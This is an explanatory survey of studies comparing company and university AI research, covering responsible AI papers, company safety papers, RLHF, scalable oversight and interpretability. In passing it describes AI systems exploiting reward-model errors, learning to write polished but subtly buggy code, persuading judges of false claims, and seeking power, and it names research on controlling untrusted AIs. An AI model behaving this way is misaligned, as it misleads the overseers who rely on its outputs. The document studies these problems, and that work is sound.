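Klinger and colleagues measured how evenly each organisation spread its papers across topics, adjusting for how much it published. Companies were less diverse on average, though MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the least diverse organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single organisations are imprecise, but they suggest that the result of comparing universities with companies may depend on which universities are included.

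### Responsible AI research

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) has the most detailed comparison for these years. Responsible AI research deals with the ethical, social and legal effects of AI. It includes fairness and much of the work on privacy and explainability. Ahmed and colleagues call other AI research "conventional".

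The study started with 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent and the 100 American universities that published most in computer science. It then collected every peer-reviewed paper indexed by Scopus that these organisations published between 2010 and 2022. This gave 679,919 papers from firms and 5,265,419 from universities, on all subjects, including medicine and economics.

Two classifiers identified the responsible AI papers. Their training data had 7,355 examples, of which 930 were about responsible AI, mostly from three AI ethics conferences. One classifier used the abstract, and the other used the title and the name of the journal or conference. The first counted for 70% of the final score and the second for 30%, and a paper needed a score above 50% to count as responsible AI.

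One check was a search of titles and abstracts for more than 170 keywords, compiled with the help of eight experts. This method finds too many papers. A search for "fairness", for instance, returns a study of how to divide the capacity of a WiFi network. In another check, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, classified the papers after being shown a few dozen hand-labelled examples.

Among the 100 firms and 100 universities with the most AI papers, firms published less responsible AI research in proportion to their conventional AI research than universities did. All three methods gave this result, and counting citations instead of papers made little difference. The gap appeared in both journals and conferences but was wider in journals.

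Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 of the main method's decisions by hand and found 92.4% correct. This offers limited reassurance, because responsible AI papers are so rare in the collection that a classifier that rejected every paper would be right more than 99% of the time. If the main method wrongly accepted one in a thousand university papers, this would add about 5,000 papers, roughly half as many as the 10,408 purely academic ones it found.

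It seems to have accepted some papers that had little to do with AI. Ahmed and colleagues sorted the results into themes, including one they called "Equitable AI". Its most typical words include "poverty", "inequality", "income" and "households", and none of its top words refers to AI or algorithms. Some of these papers are probably ordinary economics or sociology. Universities publish a great deal of both and firms very little, so these errors would raise the universities' total much more than the firms'. This may be one reason the gap is wider in journals. The gap at conferences is better evidence, since fewer economists and sociologists publish there.

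Ahmed and colleagues also report that only 34.5% of the 519 firms with at least one AI paper published any responsible AI paper. That is about 179 firms, or 10% of the original 1,771.

This figure is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because many firms publish few AI papers of any kind. If a fraction *r* of all AI papers deals with responsible AI, a firm that chooses its subjects at random and publishes *n* AI papers has at least one on responsible AI with probability

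1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each AI paper had a 2.5% chance (*r*) of being responsible AI research, the level that Ahmed and colleagues mark on their charts for reference, a firm with 10 AI papers would have a 22% chance of publishing any such research, and a firm with 100 would have a 92% chance. So if most firms publish few AI papers, only a low percentage of firms would be expected to publish responsible AI research, even if they had no aversion to the subject. Comparing proportions among the leading firms avoids this problem.

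### Which firms and which universities

The universities in this comparison are all American, but six of the ten firms with the most AI papers are based outside the United States (Nokia, Huawei, NTT, Tencent, Siemens and Alibaba). Some of the difference between sectors could therefore be a difference between countries. Comparing American firms with American universities, or adding universities from Europe and Asia, would help separate the two.

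A broader sample of universities could shift the results either way. If the leading American universities also concentrate on a few subjects within responsible AI, smaller and foreign universities might cover more of the field and make companies look even narrower. But Toner and Acharya found that European researchers published almost as much on interpretability as American researchers, so adding European universities could reduce any lead that companies have on explainability.

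The leading 100 firms also include some that most readers would not think of as AI companies, such as Exxon Mobil, Pfizer, Volvo and Halliburton. The list also includes Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the US government, and SRI International, a nonprofit. DeepMind ranks 37th, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Ahmed and colleagues praise Anthropic's work on interpretability and on training models with written principles, but they cite a preprint and a technical report, which their dataset excludes because it contains only peer-reviewed papers.

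IBM, Google and Microsoft, the three firms with the most AI papers, published responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. The finding that companies neglect responsible AI is therefore true of the average large firm that patents AI, but not of these three. The number of firms with active responsible AI programmes has grown since 2018.

Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern when they included all 1,771 firms, so choosing the leading 100 did not create the gap. But that check does not address the difference in countries or the absence of preprints. It might be fairer to say that oil companies, carmakers and telephone companies do AI research without studying its social effects, while a few large technology companies do both.

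### Companies at ethics conferences

Ahmed and colleagues also compared attendance at two kinds of conference. For responsible AI they used the three that supplied most of their training examples:

- the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT)
- the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES)
- the conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO)

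These venues published 851 papers between 2018 and 2022, while the ten conventional AI conferences in the comparison, including NeurIPS and ICML, published 63,526.

More than 250 firms had papers at each of the ten conventional conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. These counts are not a fair measure of firms' interest, because larger conferences have room for papers from more firms. FAccT had 383 papers, while the conventional conferences averaged over 6,000.

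The share of papers with a company author is a better measure. From 2018 to 2022, it stayed between roughly 20% and 23% at the ethics conferences and rose from 29% to 37% at the conventional conferences. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the analysis with fractional counting, in which an author with one university and one company affiliation counts as half a company author, and again found growth only at the conventional conferences.

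Ahmed and colleagues checked whether companies were presenting their responsible AI research at conventional conferences instead. Using their classifier, they found 1,311 responsible AI papers at the ten conventional conferences between 2010 and 2022. The company share of these papers had also stayed about the same in recent years. They also gathered a separate set of 36,022 papers by keyword from a much wider range of journals and conferences. No more than about 15% of these had a company author in any year.

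At first sight, this contradicts a more optimistic figure. According to the 2022 AI Index, an annual Stanford University report cited by Ahmed and colleagues, the number of industry co-authored papers at leading responsible AI conferences rose 71% in one year.

Both figures can be true because one is a number of papers and the other is a share. Suppose a conference publishes 100 papers one year, 20 of them with a company author, and 171 the next year, 34 of them with a company author. The number of company papers has risen by 70%, but their share is still about 20%. If the share also rose from 20% to 23%, the conference would need to grow by only about 49% to produce a 71% increase in company papers.

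Such a rise also involves few papers. Ahmed and colleagues counted 160 papers with a company author at the three conferences over five years, an average of 32 a year. A 71% rise on that base would be about 23 more papers, which a few active research groups could write.

The rise in numbers suggests that company researchers were producing more work on responsible AI, while the stable share suggests that academics were increasing theirs at about the same pace. Because companies' share of conventional AI research was growing, responsible AI was probably becoming a smaller part of their work compared with that of universities.

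Company papers also had more influence than their share would suggest. Of the 50 most cited papers from the three ethics conferences, 25 had at least one company author, and six of those had only company authors. The other 19 were collaborations, so universities deserve part of the credit. Ten of the 50 had Google authors and nine had Microsoft authors.

### Citations in patents

To find out whether companies use responsible AI research in their products, Ahmed and colleagues looked at which papers American patents cite. They matched the papers in their study to a database of more than 32 million citations from patents to research. An IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots, for example, cites several papers on ethics.

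| Papers from 2010 to 2022 that patents cite | With industry authors | With academic authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Conventional AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Other subjects | 26,970 | 140,508 |

Patents rarely draw on responsible AI research, as Ahmed and colleagues conclude, but there is also much less of it to cite than conventional AI research. Among the academic papers cited in patents, there are 2.6 on responsible AI for every 100 conventional ones. If universities publish the two kinds in about that ratio, inventors are not avoiding responsible AI papers. For company papers the figure is 1.2 per 100, which could likewise reflect how few responsible AI papers companies write.

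A proper test would compare the fraction of each kind of paper that patents cite. The result would depend on the number of responsible AI papers, which is uncertain here because Ahmed and colleagues added papers from their keyword search to this part of the study. The added papers would lower the fraction, and some were not really about responsible AI.

A separate set of 141,770 AI patents cited only three responsible AI papers from companies and 17 from universities. But the set ends in 2018, the first year of the ethics conferences in the dataset. Patents take years to write and approve, so applicants had little chance to cite research from those conferences.

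Companies can also use research without patenting anything. IBM, for example, released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with over 70 measures of fairness and methods for reducing bias. Ahmed and colleagues accept that patent citations miss this sort of use. IBM, Microsoft and Google published the most responsible AI research, and their patents also cited it most.

### Which topics companies took up less

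The companies that did publish on responsible AI often chose different topics from universities. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 10,408 papers that had only academic authors with those of 391 that had only company authors. They left out joint papers so that these would not obscure the difference.

They sorted each abstract into one of ten clusters according to its vocabulary. They also used a topic model, similar in purpose to the one Klinger and colleagues used, to estimate whether each topic was more common in company or academic abstracts. Finally, they counted the papers that contained terms from fixed lists, such as "human rights" or "carbon footprint".

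| Topic | Where it was more common |
| --- | --- |
| Explainable AI | Companies |
| Algorithmic fairness | Companies |
| Model performance and development | Companies |
| Privacy | Similar in both |
| Preventing harm | Similar in both |
| Moral and ethical questions | Universities |
| Accountability | Universities |
| Human rights | Universities |
| Environmental effects | Universities |

Companies generally favoured problems with a technical solution, while universities gave more attention to whether and how society should use AI. A random sample of 400 academic papers gave much the same results as the full set, so the difference in size between the two groups does not explain this contrast.

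The topic model also found "Societal implication" and "Equitable AI" more common at universities, but the words in the first topic are again mostly about poverty, income and inequality. If those are economics papers, the difference is mainly that companies published less economics, rather than that they avoided a branch of AI research. The result for explainable AI is more credible because two of the methods agree on it and the vocabulary is specific to AI.

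The evidence on fairness is less clear than the table suggests. In the large set of abstracts, companies were more likely than academics to write about algorithmic fairness. But in a smaller analysis of papers from the three ethics conferences, companies used the phrases "fairness metrics", "implicit bias" and "criminal justice" less often than academics did. Companies may have studied how to make a model's results more equal but written less about the institutions that use the model, or the second sample may be too small to be reliable.

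The sample is too small to support another claim by Ahmed and colleagues, that companies cover fewer topics than academics and take them up later. Only 49 of the 851 papers from the ethics conferences had no academic author, so company-only papers averaged at most about ten a year. Company papers covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven in 2022, while academic papers went from eight to all ten. The main text describes company research as becoming more concentrated over time, but the supplementary analysis it refers to shows this broadening.

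With so few papers, chance alone would leave some topics without any. If each paper were equally likely to fall into any of the ten topics, five papers would cover about four topics and twelve would cover about seven. The rise from four topics to seven could therefore be due entirely to companies writing more papers. A topic that academics studied in 2018 could easily first appear in a company paper in 2021, even if company researchers had been interested in it all along.

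These results only partly support the common summary. Responsible AI made up a larger share of universities' AI papers than of companies'. But within responsible AI, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to algorithmic fairness than universities did, and about the same share to privacy. Both subjects are attributed to universities in the summary.

A sector's overall attention to fairness depends on both proportions:

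fairness share of AI papers = responsible AI share × fairness share within responsible AI

In an invented example, 3% of universities' AI papers are about responsible AI and 10% of those are about fairness, so fairness makes up 0.30% of their AI papers. For companies, the figures are 1.5% and 15%, which gives about 0.23%. Fairness is therefore a larger share of companies' responsible AI papers than of universities', but a smaller share of their AI papers overall. To match the universities' 0.30%, companies would have to devote 20% of their responsible AI papers to fairness, twice the universities' 10%.

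## What three leading AI companies published, 2022 to 2024

Studies of the years before ChatGPT contain little about OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that these two companies and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their count, done at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, is the most detailed for this period.

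The researchers found 80 papers and placed each in one category by hand. The table also gives the numbers from the study's first version, which contained an error.

| Category | What researchers try to do | First version | Corrected version | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the outputs | 21 | 31 | 39% |
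| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 17 | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a system's worst performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by a system to gain resources or influence | 3 | 3 | 4% |
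| Honest AI | Make models report what they have learned accurately | 2 | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems whose safety follows from their design, for example by mathematical proof | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0 | 0% |
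| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model could do even if it had harmful aims | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | | **61** | **80** | |

Human feedback and mechanistic interpretability together account for 50 of the 80 papers. Depending on how Delaney and colleagues chose the papers and what they put in each category, this may be strong support for the common summary, which assigns RLHF, scalable oversight and interpretability to companies.

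### How they found the papers

Delaney and colleagues searched for papers on "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This is close to Silva and Oduro's narrow definition. It would exclude a paper about a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. The table has no row for fairness because they did not search for fairness papers, so the study cannot show that the three companies neglected the subject.

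Delaney and colleagues also left out most privacy research because it had little to do with large-scale risks. This included company research on making a model forget data about a particular person, for which they cite a 2024 paper by Jamie Hayes and others. They would have counted a paper on making a model forget how to design a bioweapon. They also mention a large body of work that tests models for privacy violations, stereotypes and hate speech, but they did not count it as safety evaluation.

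The researchers read the posts on the three companies' websites for links to research and used a program to search arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title. An arXiv paper qualified only if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, to decide what to include.

For the arXiv papers, this amounts to counting papers by first author. A paper led by a Stanford doctoral student with three OpenAI coauthors would enter the dataset only if OpenAI's website linked to it. The study also excludes papers that Google Brain, another AI group at Google, published before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

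Some papers fitted several categories, and Delaney and colleagues chose the best one for each. They used a language model to check these choices and changed some as a result. Counting each paper once keeps the total at 80, but it can make a small category look emptier than it is. For example, a paper that used a model's internal workings to detect lies could go under either interpretability or honest AI. Honest AI has only three papers, so one such choice would change its count by a third.

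On 25 September 2024 Delaney and colleagues released a new version that fixed an error in their code. The dataset grew by 19 papers, ten of them on human feedback. That category's lead over mechanistic interpretability widened from four papers to twelve. Interpretability gained two papers but fell from 28% of the total to 24%. Unlearning, which had no company papers in the earlier version, now had two. Robustness and safety evaluations kept the same shares.

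Both sets of figures still circulate, so anyone who quotes the study should check whether the total is 61 or 80. The dataset is also so small that one more paper in a category raises its share by about one percentage point. The three companies together averaged fewer than three papers a month.

### How RLHF works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that human feedback could train large neural networks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This requires a formula for the reward. Nobody knows a good formula for rewarding a backflip, and few people could demonstrate a backflip by controlling a simulated robot's joints, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks better.

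Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The robot tries the task, and a person watches two clips of its attempts, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving a score to each moment of a clip.
3. The robot's controller trains to earn as high a score as possible from the reward model.

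The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the total scores for clips A and B, then

probability that a person prefers A = exp(*R*ₐ) ÷ (exp(*R*ₐ) + exp(*R*ᵦ))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

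Contractors usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The method is affordable because the contractors saw less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The reward model can also be wrong, and a system trained against it will tend to exploit its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this. If the robot learns a strange movement that the reward model overrates, people soon see clips of it and judge it worse.

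*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. Given a request to list five ideas, it might continue with more requests like it.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so ranking is quicker than comparing one pair at a time. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and training pushed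 it toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

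InstructGPT also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. On two standard tests of social bias, however, Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement. They had hoped that following a user's intentions would include not being biased, but in this case RLHF was not a substitute for fairness research.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (OpenAI, 2022) specifies that InstructGPT learned the preferences of contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and mostly judged prompts from OpenAI's customers. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the model didn't just learn individual contractors' quirks, but it is little evidence about people who would disagree with the contractors as a whole.

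### When people cannot judge the answer

A reward model learns what people think is good, which works as long as they can recognize what is good. Suppose programmers compare two answers to a difficult coding request. Answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is polished but contains a subtle bug. If programmers notice the bug 80% of the time and otherwise choose the polished answer, the reward model learns to score A about 1.4 points higher. If they notice it only 20% of the time, it learns to score B about 1.4 points higher, and training teaches the language model to write polished code with subtle bugs.

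More comparisons would only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that 10% of choices were random. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but when people consistently miss the same kind of bug, their errors bias training in the same direction.

Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem. Delaney and colleagues add a more practical concern, that human feedback may become too slow and expensive for the amount of training advanced systems need. They describe three approaches.

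In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the answers in place of a person. In a version called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and the model judges answers against it. This greatly reduces human labour, but it moves the difficulty to the judging model, which people have to trust to apply the principles properly. Some researchers test how much this matters by having a weak model supervise a much stronger one, to stand in for humans supervising systems that surpass them.

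Debate keeps the human judge but makes judging easier. In the example above, a second model would argue against answer B and point to the line with the bug. The programmer would then only have to check one line, which is much easier than finding the bug. The method depends on true criticisms being easier to defend than false ones. If a model can convince a judge that there is a bug when there isn't, debate could make the feedback worse.

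The third approach, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person working with many copies of a trusted but limited model. Together they should do better than the person would alone. Developers train a new model to imitate the team, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat the process. Each model should be more capable than the last while still learning from a team led by a human. However, small errors could build up over many rounds.

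By 2024, RLHF and AI feedback worked well enough to train chatbots, while debate and iterated amplification were still mostly speculative. Delaney and colleagues put all four in a single category, human feedback. The 31 papers in that category therefore show that the three companies published a lot about training models on preferences, but not how much they published on scalable oversight. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists RLHF under value learning and gives scalable oversight its own heading.

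The split could change the ranking a good deal. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 29 of 107 papers on the two subjects were about scalable oversight. If the 31 company papers divided in the same proportion, about eight would be on scalable oversight, which is a tenth of the dataset and slightly behind robustness and safety evaluations. The real proportion may be quite different, but anyone could work it out from the list of papers that Delaney and colleagues published.

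The human feedback category may be too broad in another way. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, where Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the category in a comment. He thought it included nearly any paper that mentioned aligning a model by further training. If he is right, some of the 31 papers are mainly about making models more useful, and the category's lead is weaker evidence about safety research.

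### Features inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a more uniform category. One of its best-known results from this period concerns a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Examining one artificial neuron at a time usually fails to explain these activations, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

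*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) discusses superposition, a possible reason that individual neurons are hard to interpret. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many patterns, so it is hard to tell from its activity alone which concept is present.

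Dictionary learning tries to recover the patterns. Researchers train a small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum:

activations ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × pattern 1) + (strength of feature 2 × pattern 2) + …

A feature is one of these patterns, ideally corresponding to one concept. The autoencoder is trained to keep both the error in the sum and the total strength of all the features small. Keeping the total strength small leaves most features at zero for any given word. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reproduce the activations accurately by using thousands of features for every word, too many for anyone to interpret.

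At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the 512 neurons of a tiny one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They took activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given word or word fragment.

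One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the dictionary had learned only from text. To test the feature's effect, the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the paper, has a more careful example. One feature was active when a programmer misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt" in any of three programming languages. It was not active for the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it did not simply detect typos. It was also active for division by zero and other mistakes in code. When the researchers set the feature to a high value, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model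 predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

These experiments are better evidence than a list of texts that activate a feature. Such a list shows only that the feature and the concept occur together, while changing the feature shows that the model uses it. But the researchers chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, and another Claude model did much of the scoring of how well each description fitted. The researchers also had trouble measuring whether a feature is active every time its concept appears.

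The dictionaries were also incomplete, and could leave up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 11 times as many active features as the smallest, despite having 32 times as many features in total.

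Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, sycophancy, bias and bioweapons. Companies could in principle use such features to check a model before releasing it. The researchers warn against reading too much into them, because a model that represents the idea of lying may never lie. A model needs that idea to summarise a detective novel, for example. Delaney and colleagues cite the study to illustrate how interpretability might reduce risks, but agree it has shown only that this is plausible.

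Templeton and colleagues published their paper on a website for interpretability research in May 2024, and the arXiv edition followed two years later. A dataset built from arXiv or peer-reviewed journals in 2024 would not have included it.

### One company's interpretability research

Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version of the study. The corrected text repeats this figure, although the total is now 19. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or about two thirds to three quarters. Interpretability's large share may therefore mostly reflect one company's work. Delaney and colleagues, who also analysed what companies gain from each subject, suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this share better than incentives that all companies have in common.

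Anthropic's lead may be partly due to how the study searched for papers. Conmy complained that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research from these years. He listed three papers, two blog posts, and two more papers that would count if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback was.

Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and that Google DeepMind's website did not link to them. He did not want to add them afterwards because that would treat Google DeepMind differently from the other companies. Blog posts were another problem, because Anthropic's website listed some of its short research updates as papers while Google DeepMind did not list similar posts that way. Delaney and colleagues used each company's own classification, so they counted those Anthropic updates.

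Delaney is right that adding only the papers one critic knows would bias the count. Even with all seven added, though, human feedback would still lead with 36% of the 87 papers, compared with 30% (26 papers) for interpretability. Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers would fall to about half. The ranking of the two subjects therefore seems fairly safe, but Anthropic's dominance in interpretability is less certain.

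### Robustness and the empty categories

Robustness is third with ten papers, although people often describe it as a university research topic. The category includes making models resist hostile prompts and behave sensibly in new situations. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to stop at red octagons might fail to recognise a stop sign of another shape. Delaney and colleagues also mention facial recognition systems that are less accurate for people of colour, which many researchers would call a fairness problem.

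The companies may have done more on robustness than they published. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because a paper explaining how a company blocks hostile prompts could help people get around the defence. Robustness is only one paper ahead of safety evaluations, so its exact rank means little. Klinger and colleagues' finding that companies already leaned toward adversarial examples before 2020 is more informative. Together, the two results suggest that companies do not leave robustness to universities.

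The categories with no papers are less informative. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and its researchers had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. The search missed the paper "Melting Pot 2.0" because nothing in its title suggests safety. Controlling untrusted AIs was a new topic. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that described its work in those terms, and none of the three companies had led it.

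In the LessWrong discussion of the study, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea called it strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. Stein-Perlman asked how it could show that, and Cirstea answered that the number of company papers seemed tiny next to everything on arXiv. That may well be true, but Delaney and colleagues did not make that comparison. Stein-Perlman also considers paper counts a crude measure because they don't reflect quality.

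The study contains no university papers, so readers can't tell from it whether the companies favor any subject in the table more than universities do. Robustness makes up 13% of the three companies' papers, but the comparison also requires the universities' share under the same definition. Mechanistic interpretability is probably a smaller part of university research than the companies' 24%, though the study has no data to check this. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) later combined the study's data on Anthropic and OpenAI with papers from other companies and six American universities.

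## Eleven institutions compared, 2020 to March 2025

Strauss and colleagues put papers from five companies and six American universities in one dataset and sorted them all by the same categories. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University (NYU), Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The team found 9,439 papers on generative AI from these institutions between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

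The definition used in this comparison covers technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after a model's release. It is much broader than the one Delaney and colleagues used for their 2024 company count, which required a link to large-scale risks. The broader definition would include, for example, a paper on a chatbot that gives women worse career advice.

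### How they built the dataset

Most of the papers come from the open database OpenAlex. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer", "generative model" and "foundation model", and kept papers with an author from one of the eleven institutions.

This filter removes much of the research on fairness, privacy and robustness that people associate with universities. These terms would rarely appear in a paper about a loan-approval model that rejects too many women, a diagnostic model trained without pooling patient records, or an image classifier that fails in fog. The filter also removes such papers from companies. The dataset can therefore show which sector focuses more on fairness within generative AI research, but it provides little evidence about fairness research as a whole.

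The search terms also matched some irrelevant papers. "Transformer" can mean either the type of neural network behind most language models or a piece of electrical equipment, and universities with engineering departments publish papers on both.

OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers and few from OpenAI, so Strauss and colleagues collected both companies' papers from their websites. They included research blog posts but left out product promotions, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. They treated everything else on the two sites as generative AI research, so those papers did not have to match the search terms. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they think the data probably understate the companies' influence.

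Strauss and colleagues also took OpenAI and Anthropic papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset, but they left out its Google DeepMind papers and used OpenAlex for Google's. The two studies therefore share some papers, so they are not independent, although Strauss and colleagues write that their results broadly confirm the earlier count. The overlap is limited, since the earlier dataset had only 80 papers and this one has 383 safety papers from companies.

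#### Choosing and sorting the safety papers

Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, including "safety", "privacy", "bias", "alignment", "control" and "evaluation". About half the papers contained at least one. They then used a language model to remove those that weren't about safety and reliability, which eliminated about two thirds of the matches or slightly more. So large a reduction is unsurprising, because "evaluation" and "control" appear in abstracts on almost every subject in machine learning.

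The language model could not recover papers that the word search had missed. If the search matched exact words, it could have missed a paper whose abstract called a model "interpretable" but never used the word "interpretability". It could also have missed a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, if the abstract used none of the 23 terms.

A language model then read each title and abstract, put the paper in one of eight categories, and wrote a justification for its choice. Strauss and colleagues do not report how accurate these labels are, and they do not describe comparing them with human labels or testing whether a second model would agree. ETO, Ahmed and colleagues, and Silva and Oduro all published some check of this kind. Strauss and colleagues also name different models in different places: OpenAI's o3-mini for both steps in the main text, "GPT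 o4-mini" for the first step and o3-mini for the second in the appendix, and GPT-4o-mini in a note under one of the charts.

A peer-reviewed version, which Strauss and colleagues published in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026, uses the same 9,439 and 1,178 papers.

#### Dividing the credit

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counts of papers and citations for most of their results. These counts exclude credit for authors at institutions outside the eleven, which reduces the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438.

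They gave each author only one affiliation. If an author listed several and one was among the eleven institutions, they chose that one. A doctoral student who listed the University of Toronto first and Google second would therefore count as a Google author. They do not explain how they handled an author who listed two of the eleven, such as Stanford and Google, although this case matters most for comparing the sectors.

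### How much of each sector's output is safety research

Strauss and colleagues give the totals in two tables, one for whole papers and one for fractional counts. Combined, they look like this:

| | Academic | Corporate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety & Reliability, whole papers | 795 | 383 |
| All Generative AI, whole papers | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| Safety & Reliability, fractional | 438 | 255 |
| All Generative AI, fractional | 3,140 | 1,272 |

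Despite their label, the "All Generative AI" rows must contain only the papers that are not about safety. Strauss and colleagues elsewhere give the universities' total as 3,578, which is the 438 safety papers plus the 3,140 in the "All" row. They give the companies' total as 1,527, which is 255 + 1,272. The four whole-paper figures likewise add up to 9,439.

The correct shares are 12% for universities (438 of 3,578) and nearly 17% for companies (255 of 1,527). Strauss and colleagues report 12% and 16%. Dividing one row by the other would incorrectly give 14% and 20%.

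The totals for whole papers in the two columns add up to 9,439, the number of papers Strauss and colleagues report. A paper with authors from both Stanford and Google belongs in both columns, so the columns should add up to more than the number of papers. Either Strauss and colleagues assigned each mixed paper to one sector, or their 9,439 counts mixed papers twice, or there were no mixed papers. They report surprisingly little joint work between the two groups, but a Google paper with an Oxford coauthor does not count as joint work in this dataset, because Oxford is not one of the six universities.

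The difference between the companies' share of safety papers and the universities' is too large to be chance, but it may depend on a few institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic have 126 of the companies' 1,527 papers. If half of those were about safety, the other three companies would have 192 safety papers out of 1,401, or 14%, which is close to the universities' 12%. The universities' share may also be too low, because their total includes papers on electrical transformers and papers in which a medical school uses GPT to summarise records, none of which count as safety papers.

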